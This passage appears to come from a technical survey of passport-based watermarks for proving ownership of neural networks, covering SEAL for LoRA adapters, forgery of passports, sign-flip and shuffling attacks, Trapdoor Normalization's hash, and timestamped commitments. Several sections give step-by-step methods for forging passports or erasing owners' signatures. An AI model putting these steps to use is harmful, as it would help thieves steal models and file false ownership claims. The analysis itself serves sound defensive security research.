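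| Base model | Ordinary LoRA | SEAL | SEAL, C drawn from a normal distribution | With C | With C_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 81.67 | 82.73 | 83.78 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.07 | 84.84 | 87.85 | 84.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 78.43 | 77.55 | 78.68 | 76.3 | 76.6 |

On this task, SEAL did about as well as LoRA, and better when C came from a normal distribution. On questions about images, it scored 63.1% to LoRA's 66.9%, although Oh and colleagues call the two comparable. Training on LLaMA-2-7B took 19.6 hours with SEAL and 12.0 with LoRA.

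To check for the watermark, an owner who has B and A can extract C from the published adapter and test whether the match is better than chance. The match remained significant after a further round of training, and it also remained significant until an attacker had set 99.9% of the adapter's weights to zero.

Oh and colleagues explain that extraction can't settle a dispute between rival claimants because a forger can choose his own A and C and calculate a B that fits. They therefore use a fidelity check. The claimant submits B, A and two passports, C_a and C_b. The verifier confirms that B C_a A = B′A′, then measures accuracy with each passport. The claim passes if the two accuracies differ by no more than a threshold. Oh and colleagues set this threshold at the accuracy gap between the owner's two passports, which is 0.5 points for LLaMA-2-7B, 3.7 for Mistral-7B and 0.3 for Gemma-2B.

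To test how closely a forged second passport must match the genuine one, C_p, they blended C_p with a forger's matrix. Performance held up until the forger's matrix made up about 60% of the blend. They write that a forgery would have to be more than 60% similar to C_p, but their plot measures dissimilarity, so about 40% of the genuine matrix seems to be enough.

A forger doesn't need C_p, data or training, because the test as printed sets no minimum difference between C_a and C_b. He can submit the published matrices B′ and A′, with the identity matrix I as C_a and 1.001 × I as C_b. The product B′IA′ equals B′A′, so the first condition holds. Using C_b instead changes the adapter by 0.1%, which should barely affect its accuracy.

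Oh and colleagues argue that one such factorization can't produce two working passports. Their proof shows that, if B and A have full rank, two different passports can't produce exactly the same adapter. But the test requires only similar accuracy. They add that even if a forgery succeeded, the owner's passports would still verify. This is true, but it doesn't defend against an ambiguity attack, in which both the owner's and the forger's passports verify.

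A forger could still get round a simple fix that required the two passports to differ by some minimum amount. A rank-32 adapter is a sum of 32 pieces, some of which matter very little. The forger can shrink the weakest piece a millionfold in B and enlarge its entry in C_a by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. If he then sets that entry to zero in C_b, the two passports look almost completely different, but the adapter loses only its least important piece. In another test, Oh and colleagues cut a Gemma-2B adapter from 32 pieces to as few as one, and its accuracy stayed the same.

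### Passports on transformers

The base models in the SEAL tests are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. But the passport protects only the adapter and does not involve normalization. No published work appears to train passport layers or keyed normalization into a transformer at the scale of current language models. *CHIP*, one of the newer passport designs, still describes convolutional layers. Research on proving ownership of language models has gone in other directions. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), for example, propose a fingerprint in *iSeal* that puts identifying features into both the model and a separate module. They report successful verification on 12 language models under more than ten attacks.

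Transformers have normalization layers with a scale factor for each channel, so a sign signature would fit. The passport formula fits less well because it computes these factors from the weights of the single layer that feeds the normalization. In a typical transformer, the normalization receives the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs, so a designer would have to choose which weights to tie the passport to.

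The greater obstacle is probably that the owner of a large language model would have to commit to the scheme, and possibly to twice the training time, before the most expensive training run. A SEAL passport for a 7-billion-parameter model added less than eight hours.

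## Forged passports that keep the model's accuracy (2022–2023)

The image classifiers of 2019 and 2020 resisted the forgery attacks their designers tried, but those attacks may have used poor search methods. To keep a stolen model accurate with a forged passport, an attacker needs scale factors and biases that work with the model's kernels, and then a passport that produces them. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found such factors with a small amount of data. Turning them into a passport takes only linear algebra, because the layer uses very little of the image a claimant presents.

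### Nine numbers per channel

As a 3 × 3 kernel slides across a passport, each of its weights meets the passport's values one after another. The layer multiplies, adds and averages, so the scale factor is

γ = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_k w_ck S_ck

where n is the number of positions, w_ck is the kernel's k-th weight for channel c, and S_ck is the sum of all the passport values that this weight meets. Apart from the borders, every weight meets every value in its channel. All nine sums then equal n × m_c, where m_c is the channel's mean, and the formula shrinks to

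γ = Σ_c m_c (w_c1 + … + w_c9).

As with the 1 × 1 kernel of the earlier toy case, only the channel means then matter.

Convolution layers usually surround their input with a ring of zeros so that the output keeps its size, which complicates this slightly. The kernel's central weight is still multiplied by every value in the channel, but a weight in its top row is multiplied by a row of zeros instead of the channel's bottom row. The nine sums therefore differ, and they depend only on the channel's total, the sums of its four outer edges and the values at its four corners. In an 8 × 8 channel, a forger can rearrange the inner 36 values in any order without changing any factor.

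AlexNet's fifth convolution, Conv5, has 256 input channels, and a passport enters the calculation as nine sums per channel, or 2,304 in total. Each of the layer's 256 kernels gives one equation, so a forger who wants a particular list of scale factors has 256 equations in 2,304 unknowns, which leaves 2,048 unknowns free. The forger solves the equations, fills each channel with values that have the right nine sums, and does the same for the biases.

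Three conditions apply:

- The kernels must be linearly independent, which trained kernels almost always are, although a kernel that pruning has set entirely to zero gives a factor of zero for every passport.
- The forger must be free to use any values. If the verifier accepts only a limited range, or only feature maps of real photographs, the solution may fall outside it.
- There must be at least as many sums as kernels. The first convolution of a ResNet-18 for small images typically has 64 kernels but only three colour channels, which give 27 sums. A forger can't produce an arbitrary list of 64 factors there.

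Chen and colleagues relied on experiments and left the theory of substitute passports to future work. The derivation above requires only the 2019 formula, but it is not from their paper.

This is enough to forge passports for the 2019 schemes V2 and V3. As with the 2020 design, a thief can take working factors from the public normalization layers, and in AlexNet he can solve for passports that reproduce them exactly. A V1 model's weights contain no such factors, so a thief without the passport must first find some.

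### A detour that helps the search

Chen and colleagues give their forger the kernels of a V1-style model and a small set of labelled images. The forger can tell which layers use passports because their factors are missing. He puts an ordinary normalization layer in each of those places, with every scale factor set to 1 and every bias set to 0. He then trains these scale factors and biases to reduce the classification error while keeping the kernels fixed.

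They first checked that scale factors other than the owner's could work. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with one passport layer after the first convolution, they initialized the 64 factors to various combinations of +1 and −1 and retrained with the full training set. Accuracy stayed close to the genuine passport's 94.70%, though only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's. In this layer, all 64 factors must be computed from the same 27 sums, so there may be no passport that could produce the factors they found.

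With only a little data, training the factors directly works much less well. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the tendency that Fan and colleagues had described in 2019, that scale factors rarely cross zero during training. To help them cross, they put a small trainable network between each stored factor γ and the layer that applies it:

γ″ = w₂ · g(w₁γ + b₁) + b₂ + γ

In the per-channel version, w₁ and w₂ are lists of ten numbers, and every channel has its own pair. The function g is a leaky ReLU, and the last term adds the stored factor directly to the small network's output, which makes training easier. The all-channel version uses the same formula, but γ is the list of all C factors in the layer, w₁ and w₂ are matrices, and there are C/8 hidden values between them. In both versions, the forger trains the biases directly.

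Using the small network doesn't give the forger any factors that he couldn't have reached by training them directly. Once training ends, the network always receives the same input and gives the same output, so he can copy that output into a normalization layer and discard the network. The network only changes how training searches for the factors. Direct training moves each factor according to its own gradient, whereas in the all-channel version a change to one hidden value moves many factors at once, so a whole group of signs can change together.

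On a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers, a two-layer detour network restored the accuracy to 92.24%, while detour networks with three to five layers reached only 84% to 87%. The choice of g changed the accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

### How close the forgeries came

In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the forger had 10% of the owner's training images. The table gives accuracies in percent and, in brackets, the share of signature bits that differ from the owner's.

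| Network | Passport layers | Genuine passport | Per-channel forgery | All-channel forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | First 3 | 90.08 | 87.48 (13%) | 88.95 (41%) |
| AlexNet | All 5 | 88.88 | 82.49 (28%) | 88.20 (80%) |
| ResNet-18 | First only | 94.89 | 93.85 (3%) | 94.94 (25%) |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.30 | 88.96 (45%) | 92.87 (39%) |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 94.81 | 83.92 (37%) | 92.11 (47%) |

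The all-channel forgeries came within 1.2 points of the genuine passport's accuracy on AlexNet and within 2.7 on ResNet-18. The per-channel version fell further behind as the number of passport layers grew. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it does not account for relations between channels.

An unrelated signature would differ from the owner's in about half its bits. The per-channel forgery with one passport layer differed in only 3%, or two bits out of 64, so the forger had found nearly all of the owner's signs without seeing them. The forged passport is a poor basis for a rival claim because it carries nearly all of the owner's signature. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that signs rarely change, since every factor started at +1 and about 30 of the 64 would have crossed zero if the owner's signature had the usual mix of signs.

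The small network helped most when data was scarce. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers had 75.05% accuracy with the genuine passport. A forger with 2% of the training data, or 1,000 images, reached 70.12% with the all-channel version and 53.91% with direct training. With 10% of the data, the all-channel version reached 73.26% and direct training reached 70.73%.

These forgers trained on images that the owner had also used. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10 so that the owner trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 images and the forger used the other 10,000. The genuine passport gave 93.12% accuracy, and the all-channel forgery gave 92.17% with 92% of the signature bits changed. The forgery's accuracy fell to 90.07% with 4,000 images and to 85.67% with 2,000, barely above the per-channel version's 85.26%.

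The 92% difference is odd because a forged signature unrelated to the owner's would differ in about 50% of its bits. This one is almost the owner's signature with every sign reversed. Chen and colleagues call the high figure an interesting phenomenon but don't explain it.

The attack did worst on Caltech-256, a photo collection with 256 categories. With ten passport layers and 10% of the training data, accuracy fell from 55.43% with the genuine passport to 47.85% with the forged one. With five passport layers, it fell from 54.34% to 52.23%. The paper's abstract gives the gap as less than 2%, which fits many of the CIFAR results, but the gap was larger on Caltech-256, for the 18-layer ResNet, and for the CIFAR-100 forgery with 2% of the data.

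Even the Caltech-256 forgery would pass the 20% fidelity threshold that Fan and colleagues set for ResNet-18. Direct training on CIFAR-100 with only 3% of the data reached 62.86% and would also pass. The 3% threshold they set for AlexNet is harder to meet. In a separate test on an AlexNet with five passport layers, the genuine passport scored 90.20%. The all-channel forgery scored 88.16% with 10% of the data, which would pass, and 86.70% with 5%, which would fail.

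### Why earlier forgers did so much worse

In 2019, a forger with all the training data reached at most 38% accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues reached only 11.50% against the same design in 2020. In 2023, Chen and colleagues reached 70.73% with a tenth of the data and without the small network. Adding the network raised accuracy by another 2.5 points, so most of the improvement over the earlier attacks must have a different cause.

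The number of passport layers doesn't seem to explain the difference. The 2023 network had ten, while the 2019 ResNet-18 had them only in its last block, and more passport layers generally made forging harder in the 2023 tests. The starting values are a more likely explanation. A scale factor of 1 and a bias of 0 are a sensible start because they leave the standardized values unchanged, whereas Zhang and colleagues started from random values.

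Their forger may also have adjusted the passport itself, which makes the search slow. Each passport value only slightly affects a scale factor, because the layer multiplies it by small weights and then averages over all positions. For Conv5 with kernel weights of typical initial size, a rough calculation suggests that a plain gradient step on the passport moves the scale factors about a thirtieth as far as the same step on the factors themselves. An optimizer that adapts its step size would offset some of this slowness.

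None of the three papers tests these explanations against each other. But the same type of network on the same dataset scored 11.50%, 38% and 70.73% without any special trick, which suggests that the early results mostly reflected how much effort went into the search.

### From factors to a rival claim

The 2023 attack produces two lists of numbers for each layer, but the 2019 procedure requires the claimant to present a passport. Solving the linear equations turns the lists into a passport if the layer has enough input channels. The first convolution of a ResNet-18 has too few. An owner might therefore use passports only in layers where the kernels outnumber the sums, although Chen and colleagues didn't consider such a design.

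The signs of the forged scale factors also don't spell a readable name, because the forger trains only to reduce classification error. A meaningless string is enough if the verifier accepts random bits, which the 2019 code embeds by default. A forger who wants a name could add the sign loss to the training, but this would lower accuracy by an amount these tests did not measure.

Chen and colleagues did choose the signature in advance when they adapted the all-channel attack to three other watermarks, including the 2017 one by Uchida and colleagues. They extracted every bit of the new signatures, and accuracy fell by at most 0.61 points.

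They suggest two possible remedies. The first is to place the passport layers at random positions determined by a secret key. This would make a V1 model harder to restore, provided the missing factors didn't reveal the positions. It does less against a rival claim, because the forger can name his own positions, and the verifier can't tell which are right unless the owner registered the key beforehand.

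The other suggestion is to move the signature from the weights to the activations (the values the network computes from an input) and to require that their statistics stay within a narrow range specific to the signature. Moving the signature is not enough by itself, because DeepSigns, another of the three watermarks they forged, already stores its signature in activations. The defense would therefore depend on the narrow range, which they didn't implement or test.

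### Changing the kernels but not the model

A thief can also attack the owner's evidence directly. *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to rewrite a network's weights without changing its outputs. *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2023) is the version of that paper published at KDD, a data-mining conference.

One of the three is the sign flip that also defeats the signature in image generators. Under batch normalization, the thief negates a kernel, its public scale factor and the stored mean, and the model's outputs stay the same. But the owner of a passport model computes the signature from the kernel and the passport, and

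Avg(−W ∗ P_γ) = −Avg(W ∗ P_γ)

so the signature bit flips. The thief doesn't need to know the passport, or even that the model has one. He can flip half the channels at random, and the owner then reads noise.

The other two changes are shuffling and rescaling. To shuffle, the thief reorders a layer's channels and rearranges the next layer's weights to match. To rescale, he multiplies a channel's output by a positive number and divides the next layer's weights for that channel by the same number. Yan and colleagues used powers of two from 1 to 65,536. In both cases the next layer's weights no longer match its passport, whose channels still have their old order and scale. Rescaling can therefore reverse the sign of a weighted sum even though it never reverses the sign of a weight.

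Yan and colleagues tested the changes on nine watermarking schemes. After all three changes, between 48% and 53% of the extracted bits were wrong in every scheme. The table gives their results, in percentages, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with each of the two passport designs.

| Change to the weights | 2019 design, wrong bits | 2019 design, accuracy with passport | 2020 design, wrong bits | 2020 design, accuracy with passport |
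|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.89 | 0 | 72.74 |
| Sign flips | 50.00 | 4.91 | 44.77 | 1 |
| Shuffling | 50.43 | 1.77 | 50.54 | 1 |
| Rescaling | 48.28 | 1.13 | 22.05 | 1 |
| All three | 52.15 | 0.30 | 51.73 | 1 |

Deployment accuracy stayed at 67.94% for the 2019 design and 74.78% for the 2020 design. The attack takes a few matrix multiplications and no data. Fine-tuning and pruning, the removal attacks used in earlier tests, had lowered the stolen model's accuracy or required more training, and they left most of the signature in place.

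### What happens to the passport branch

After a sign flip, the owner loses both the signature and the accuracy that was supposed to confirm it. In the 2019 design with group normalization, the flip reverses the signs of the standardized value x̂, the passport's scale factor γ and the passport's bias β. The first two reversals cancel, but the bias stays reversed, so the channel computes γx̂ − β instead of γx̂ + β.

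In the earlier toy case, the scale factor was 0.34. If the bias is 0.2, flipping its sign changes the output for a standardized value of 1.5 from 0.71 to 0.31. For a standardized value of −0.3, the output changes from about 0.10 to −0.30, which ReLU turns into zero. Before ReLU, each flipped channel is wrong by twice its bias, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

The flip damages the 2020 design more because the owner's branch stores its own mean. If that mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the layer standardizes an input of 3 to 1. After the flip, the input is −3, and the layer standardizes it to −5 instead of −1. The learned network that produces the factors also receives −wp instead of wp, and its leaky ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently, so its output isn't simply the negative of the old one.

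As a network is altered, its accuracy with the passport collapses well before its signature does. When Yan and colleagues altered one channel in sixteen in a network with the 2020 design, 8% of the signature bits were wrong, which would still be overwhelming evidence of a match, but accuracy with the passport dropped from 72.73% to 1%. The fidelity check, which was meant to expose forgers, would therefore reject the rightful owner.

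### Limits under group normalization

Group normalization computes one mean for a whole group of channels, so the thief can't flip the sign of a single channel. Suppose a group has two channels that average 2 and 4, giving a group mean of 3. If he flips both, the mean becomes −3 and the sign changes cancel, but if he flips only the first, the mean becomes 1 and the network's output changes. Yan and colleagues describe flipping all the channels of a group together but don't explicitly state this restriction.

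Under group normalization, the signature bits in a group either all flip or all stay the same. In a layer with 256 channels in groups of 16, for example, each group holds two letters. An owner who suspects sign flips can read each group both as it stands and with its bits flipped, then keep the version that matches. Sign flips alone therefore can't erase the signature, even though they ruin the accuracy that the passport gives.

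Shuffling does more damage, although the thief can move channels only within a group or move whole groups. When he rescales, he must use the same number for every channel in a group. The table's results for the 2019 design come from a network with group normalization, so the three changes together work well enough on that network.

Yan and colleagues also say that a thief can write any signature into the scale factors of a model with the 2019 design by choosing which signs to flip. With batch normalization, he can set each sign separately. With group normalization, he can only flip whole groups and reorder the channels inside them. The number of positive signs in a group therefore either stays the same or swaps with the number of negative ones, which rules out many signatures.

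Where batch normalization lets the signs be chosen freely, a thief can make a complete rival claim of ownership. He flips channels until the signs of the public scale factors encode his name, then solves linear equations for a passport that produces those factors. His passport works perfectly on the altered copy, and the owner's doesn't work at all.

### Who needs the genuine passport

In the 2022 attack, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the attacker has the model's weights but knows nothing about the watermark or the training data. Yan and colleagues used the genuine passport only to measure the damage afterwards. Chen and colleagues nevertheless dismissed the attack as unrealistic because, they wrote, it assumes that the attacker has the authorized passport.

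The two teams probably disagree because they had different schemes in mind. Yan and colleagues attacked models that, like V2, also run without a passport. These models contain public factors that the thief can adjust along with the kernels. V1 has no public factors, and a thief without the passport has no working model to preserve. He could first run the 2023 search to get one, then flip and shuffle the result.

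### Putting the channels back

Yan and colleagues considered whether an owner could undo the changes before verification. They said this would not be easy, because the thief can combine all three and then fine-tune or prune the model. They suggested that future watermarks sort the weights before embedding, so that a shuffle would make no difference.

But an owner who has kept the original model can compare each of its kernels with each kernel in the altered copy. In the first layer, every altered kernel is an original kernel multiplied by a positive or negative number, so only the right pair will be exactly proportional. The match reveals the kernel's old position and any sign flip, and comparing the kernels and normalization settings reveals the rescaling. The owner then corrects the next layer's input weights and repeats the comparison there. A layer with 256 kernels takes 65,536 comparisons,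 which a computer can do quickly. Light fine-tuning would blur the match but probably not hide it.

A verifier has to control this step, because a claimant who can freely reorder and flip channels can write almost any name into the model. The correction has to follow from a copy of the original weights that the owner filed before the dispute. If the kernels match that copy one by one, the match already proves that one model derives from the other, and the passport adds little.

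Other researchers have tried other ways to recover the channels. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021), which appeared before the attack by Yan and colleagues, combines an error-correcting code with specially generated inputs that reveal the order of a layer's neurons. Its experiments cover shuffling.

The 2023 structural attack adds channels instead of rearranging them. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* calls the added channels dummy neurons because they leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In the simplest case, the next layer gives a new channel a weight of zero, but the enlarged layer has more channels than the owner's passport was made for.

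*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) argues that owners can reverse this attack too. It reports that scores rise from 0.41–0.46 to 1.0 for the 2019 passport design, and from 0.52–0.54 to 1.0 for the 2020 design. The starting scores are close to chance for a string of bits. Recovering the channels restores the owner's evidence, but it doesn't invalidate a forged passport, because the forger can reorder, flip and rescale the passport's channels to fit the restored model.

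## Tying the signature to the passport with a hash (2023)

Chen and colleagues forged passports from a stolen model and a small set of images. A forger who also has the genuine passport has an easier task because he starts with numbers that already work. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification*, studied this oracle-passport attack and proposed a defense. In their design, the owner computes the signature from the passport with a hash function instead of choosing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string.

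### A forger who starts from the real passport

Liu and colleagues describe two ways a forger could get the genuine passport. An employee could take a copy when leaving the company, or the owner could reveal it by using it in a public verification. They conclude that an owner can verify a model publicly only once, because afterwards everyone knows the passport.

The forger keeps the model's weights fixed, adds noise to the genuine passport p, and trains only the noise. He wants a passport p̃ that looks as different from p as possible while keeping

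L(D, p̃) + E

small. L is the classification loss on data D with the forged passport inserted, and E is the sign loss for the owner's signature. Liu and colleagues measured the difference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical passports, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. They trained the noise for 200 epochs. The table gives their 2023 results for ResNet-18 with batch normalization, with accuracies in percent.

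| | 2019 design, genuine | 2019 design, forged | Similarity | 2020 design, genuine | 2020 design, forged | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.86 | 94.92 | −0.44 | 95.08 | 95.08 | −0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.82 | 75.63 | −0.51 | 76.01 | 76.03 | −0.53 |
| Caltech-101 | 69.15 | 68.03 | −0.02 | 72.59 | 72.42 | −0.02 |
| Caltech-256 | 54.87 | 54.50 | −0.37 | 55.00 | 55.00 | −0.39 |

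Every forged passport reproduced the whole signature. The results with group normalization were similar, and no forgery in either set lowered accuracy by more than 1.3 points.

Many passports give the same factors, so Fan and colleagues had already seen a similar result in 2019. They didn't consider it a successful forgery because the passport still encoded the owner's signature. A forger's picture that produces the words "property of Alice" supports Alice's claim rather than the forger's. The attack creates a rival claim only if the signature is a meaningless string or the judge treats the picture itself as proof of ownership.

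### The signature as a fingerprint of the passport

In Trapdoor Normalization, the owner hashes the passport before training and turns each 0 into −1 and each 1 into +1:

ξ = SGN(HASH(p))

The result ξ is the signature, which stays fixed throughout training. As in the 2020 design, the sign loss acts on the averages that the kernels produce from the passport, but here only on those from p_γ, the passport for the scale factors. At verification, the judge computes the signs from the model's kernels and the claimant's passport, hashes the passport, and compares the signs with the hash. The judge also runs the usual fidelity check.

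Suppose a layer has only eight channels and the genuine passport hashes to 01110100. Training gives the eight averages the matching signs. A forger finds another passport that produces the same signs, but it hashes to 11010010, which agrees in only four places. If he changes the last digit of one value in his passport, the signs stay the same and the hash becomes another random-looking string. With eight bits, he would succeed after about 256 attempts, but with 128 bits he would need about 3 × 10³⁸. He can't use gradient descent, because a small change in the passport doesn't move the hash gradually towards its target.

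The hash also prevents the linear algebra attack that worked against the earlier designs. A forger can still solve for a passport that produces any chosen signs, but the passport's hash will be unrelated to those signs.

The scale factors and biases come from a different calculation:

γ_p = MLP(Max(W ∗ p_γ)) and β_p = MLP(Max(W ∗ p_β))

Max takes the largest value in each channel instead of the average. Liu and colleagues chose it because they expected the larger values to make the watermark more robust. A channel can have a negative average and still contain a large positive value, so its signature bit is a poor guide to its scale factor. MLP is a small learned network with one hidden layer, much like the one Zhang and colleagues added in 2020.

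### Replaying the first half of the network

Like the 2020 design, Trapdoor Normalization has two sets of affine factors. Users receive γ_d and β_d, and the owner computes γ_p and β_p from the passport for verification. The network has to be trained with both sets, which roughly doubled training time in earlier designs.

Liu and colleagues noticed that much of this work is repeated. They put passports only in the last three normalization layers, so both modes do the same calculation up to the first of those layers. A "replay cell" stores the result at that point during the deployment pass, and the verification pass starts from the stored values. The training step then adds both classification losses and the sign loss and updates the weights once. The reuse is exact because both passes use the same images and the weights don't change between them.

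In a ResNet-18 for small images, the last two or three convolutions account for about 14% to 20% of the multiplications. If training time is proportional to multiplications, the second mode should increase it by about the same percentage, instead of nearly 100%. Liu and colleagues present their timings only as a plot, but they write that the method adds less than half as much time as earlier methods.

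The 2019 and 2020 designs could also use replay cells, because the saving doesn't depend on the hash. How much is saved depends on where the passports are, and an owner who puts one in the first normalization layer has almost nothing to replay.

### Accuracy and later training

The next table gives deployment accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets and both types of normalization.

| | Unprotected | 2019 design | 2020 design | Trapdoor Normalization |
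|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.24 | 63.01 | 66.97 | 67.08 |
| VGG-11 | 67.43 | 66.89 | 67.44 | 67.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.59 | 72.11 | 72.25 | 72.47 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain on ResNet-18 to the learned network, but the 2019 design also beat the unprotected model without one. More than half of the gain comes from one case, Caltech-101 with batch normalization, where accuracy rose from 69.37% to 74.09%. Caltech-101 is a small dataset, so some of this may be chance.

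Verification accuracy was often lower than deployment accuracy. The largest gap was 3.6 points, for AlexNet on Caltech-256. A judge who applied Fan and colleagues' 3% threshold for AlexNet would reject the genuine passport of that model's owner.

The method also worked on networks that classify graphs, such as maps of who knows whom. All the signature bits were readable, and accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of that of the unprotected networks. Since the judge checks a hash, the passport doesn't have to be a recognizable picture.

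The evidence on removal attacks is mixed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 for a new dataset in eight tests, and at least 97.5% of the signature bits survived in six of them. In the other two, both from Caltech-101 to Caltech-256, 90.56% and 95.51% survived. In the same experiments, models protected only by a trigger set gave at most 19% of the trigger images their assigned labels.

*CHIP* retested Trapdoor Normalization in 2025 and got worse results. After AlexNet was trained on a new dataset, between 82% and 92% of the bits matched, with an average of 87.37%. ResNet-18 also averaged about 87%. The 2023 and 2025 experiments used the same number of epochs and the same learning rate, but their results differ sharply even for the 2020 design, where a ResNet-18 moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 matched 99.93% of the bits in 2023 and 83.79% in 2025. *CHIP* proposes a competing method, so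 its results call for some caution, but the disagreement leaves it unclear how many wrong bits an owner should expect.

Liu and colleagues also report that in most cases over 90% of the bits survived knowledge distillation, in which one network is trained on another's outputs. This is surprising, because a new network that starts from random kernels should match only about half the bits. The result would make sense if the new network started with the stolen weights, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether it did.

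### The odds of matching by chance

For a fixed model, each bit of a forged passport's hash has an even chance of agreeing with the corresponding sign. If the signature has n bits and the judge tolerates d wrong ones, the probability that a forgery passes is at most

2⁻ⁿ (en/d)ᵈ

where e is about 2.718. Liu and colleagues applied this bound to 320 bits with 10% of them wrong and got 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. But they used MD5, a hash function that produces only 128 bits. Stretching one hash over 320 channels doesn't add any independent bits. If each of the three layers has its own passport and its own hash, a forger can still search for them one layer at a time.

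With 128 bits and no errors allowed, the probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If 12 bits may differ, the second factor in the bound is (2.718 × 128/12)¹², or about 3.5 × 10¹⁷, which raises the bound to about 10⁻²¹. Adding up the exact probabilities for 0 to 12 errors gives 8 × 10⁻²³.

This is the probability for a single attempt, and each one takes little computation. The forger first uses the oracle-passport attack to get a passport with the right signs and good accuracy. He then varies the last digits of a few values, which barely affects the model, and computes a new hash each time. MD5 processes a file in 64-byte blocks, so if he changes only the end of the file, he has to recompute only the last block or two.

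| Wrong bits allowed | Chance per attempt | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 6 (5%) | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 12 (9%) | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10²² |
| 17 (13%) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

A fast graphics card computes roughly 10¹¹ MD5 hashes a second, so the search would take about 4,000 years with 12 errors allowed but about two months with 17. The 13% tolerance in the last row corresponds to the average damage that *CHIP* measured after retraining for a new task. A judge who allows for that damage would also accept a forger willing to run the two-month search, but the 5% tolerance that *CHIP* proposes would often lead the judge to reject the real owner.

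A longer hash solves this problem. With 512 independent bits, the probability of matching by chance with at most 13% of them wrong is below 10⁻⁶⁸. *CHIP* uses SHA-512, which produces a 512-bit hash.

Since 2004, cryptographers have also been able to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. This doesn't help a thief much, because he needs a passport whose hash matches signs that are already fixed, and no practical shortcut is known for that. An employee who prepares the passport before training could secretly make a second one with the same hash. But if the two differ in only a few bytes, they are practically the same passport, and if they show different pictures, the second one's signs will be random, since training fits the kernels only to the first. The length of the hash is therefore a bigger concern than these collisions.

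Liu and colleagues tested the oracle-passport attack only on the older designs and relied on the probability bound for their own. *CHIP* tested the attack on their design, giving the forger the genuine passport and 30% of the training data. On AlexNet with batch normalization, the forged passports matched every sign and came within about 1.5 points of the genuine passport's accuracy. The hashes of the forged passports matched only 47% to 53% of the signs, so the hash check would have rejected them all.

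### Forgers who change the weights

The probability bound applies to a forger who leaves the model unchanged. A thief who alters his copy can follow the same steps as the owner: choose a passport, hash it, and adjust the kernels until their signs match the hash.

With batch normalization, he can do this without training. He computes the average that each kernel produces from his passport. Wherever the sign is wrong, he applies the sign flip that Yan and colleagues used to erase signatures, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. His passport now matches every bit of its own hash. As with the 2020 design, he can also build a network that turns his passport into γ_d and β_d, so his passport passes the fidelity check as well. None of these steps requires data or the genuine passport.

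Group normalization prevents the thief from flipping single channels, but he can change the kernels slightly instead. A kernel in AlexNet's fifth convolution has 2,304 weights, and its sign depends only on the kernel's component along one direction, which the passport determines. For a passport of random values, that component is typically about 1/√2304, or 2%, of the kernel's length. Pushing it just past zero therefore changes the kernel by little more than 2%, and only about half the kernels need changing. This would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, and the thief could recover some of the loss with a little fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues tested neither of these attacks.

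Nudging leaves most of the owner's signature in place, so the thief's copy contains both signatures while the owner's model contains only one. This suggests that the thief's copy came later. Flipping half the kernels removes this clue. Each party's passport then fails on the other's model, so the judge has two models that compute the same outputs, each with a different valid passport, and can't use the hashes to determine which model came first.

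### A signature without a name

*CHIP* points out that the owner of a model with Trapdoor Normalization can no longer choose the signature or keep it private from people who have the passport. The loss of privacy is minor, because anyone with both the passport and the weights could already compute the signs in the 2019 design. The only people who newly gain access to the signature are those who have the passport but not the model.

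Losing the freedom to choose the signature is more serious, because the signature can no longer contain a name. The former employee can submit the genuine passport instead of forging one, and it will give the right accuracy, signs and hash. The owner will submit an identical file, so the judge can't tell whose it is. In the 2019 design, that file would have produced the owner's name.

Liu and colleagues treat the passport itself as the ownership information and mention "certified ownership proofs", but don't explain what these proofs are. The owner could use a picture that identifies the company, or hash the company's name together with the passport. An insider who substituted his own name would get a different hash. *CHIP* later added a text certificate to the hash for this purpose.

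A hashed passport also requires careful storage. If someone saves the picture in another format or rounds the stored values, the model will probably work as well as before, but the hash will no longer match.

### Filing the evidence before release

An older way to settle such disputes is to establish who had the evidence first. Adelsbach and Sadeghi recommended time-stamps for images in 2003, and Adi and colleagues had owners publish commitments to their trigger sets. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), a different team, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, made a dated commitment part of their general procedure for resolving disputes.

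Before releasing a model, the owner computes a cryptographic commitment to their name, the model and the evidence, and posts it on a public record that timestamps it. If two parties later present valid evidence for the same model, the judge accepts the earlier claim. A forger can't fit a watermark to the model until he has it, and by then the owner has already posted the commitment.

The same procedure works for passports. Solving equations, flipping kernels and searching for a hash all require the stolen model, so a passport forged in any of these ways has a later date. The owner can also reveal the passport in court and use it again in the next dispute, because copies made afterwards can't change the original date. Liu, Zhang and colleagues add that an owner can link a model to a name by including the name in the commitment. Filing adds no training time and doesn't affect accuracy.

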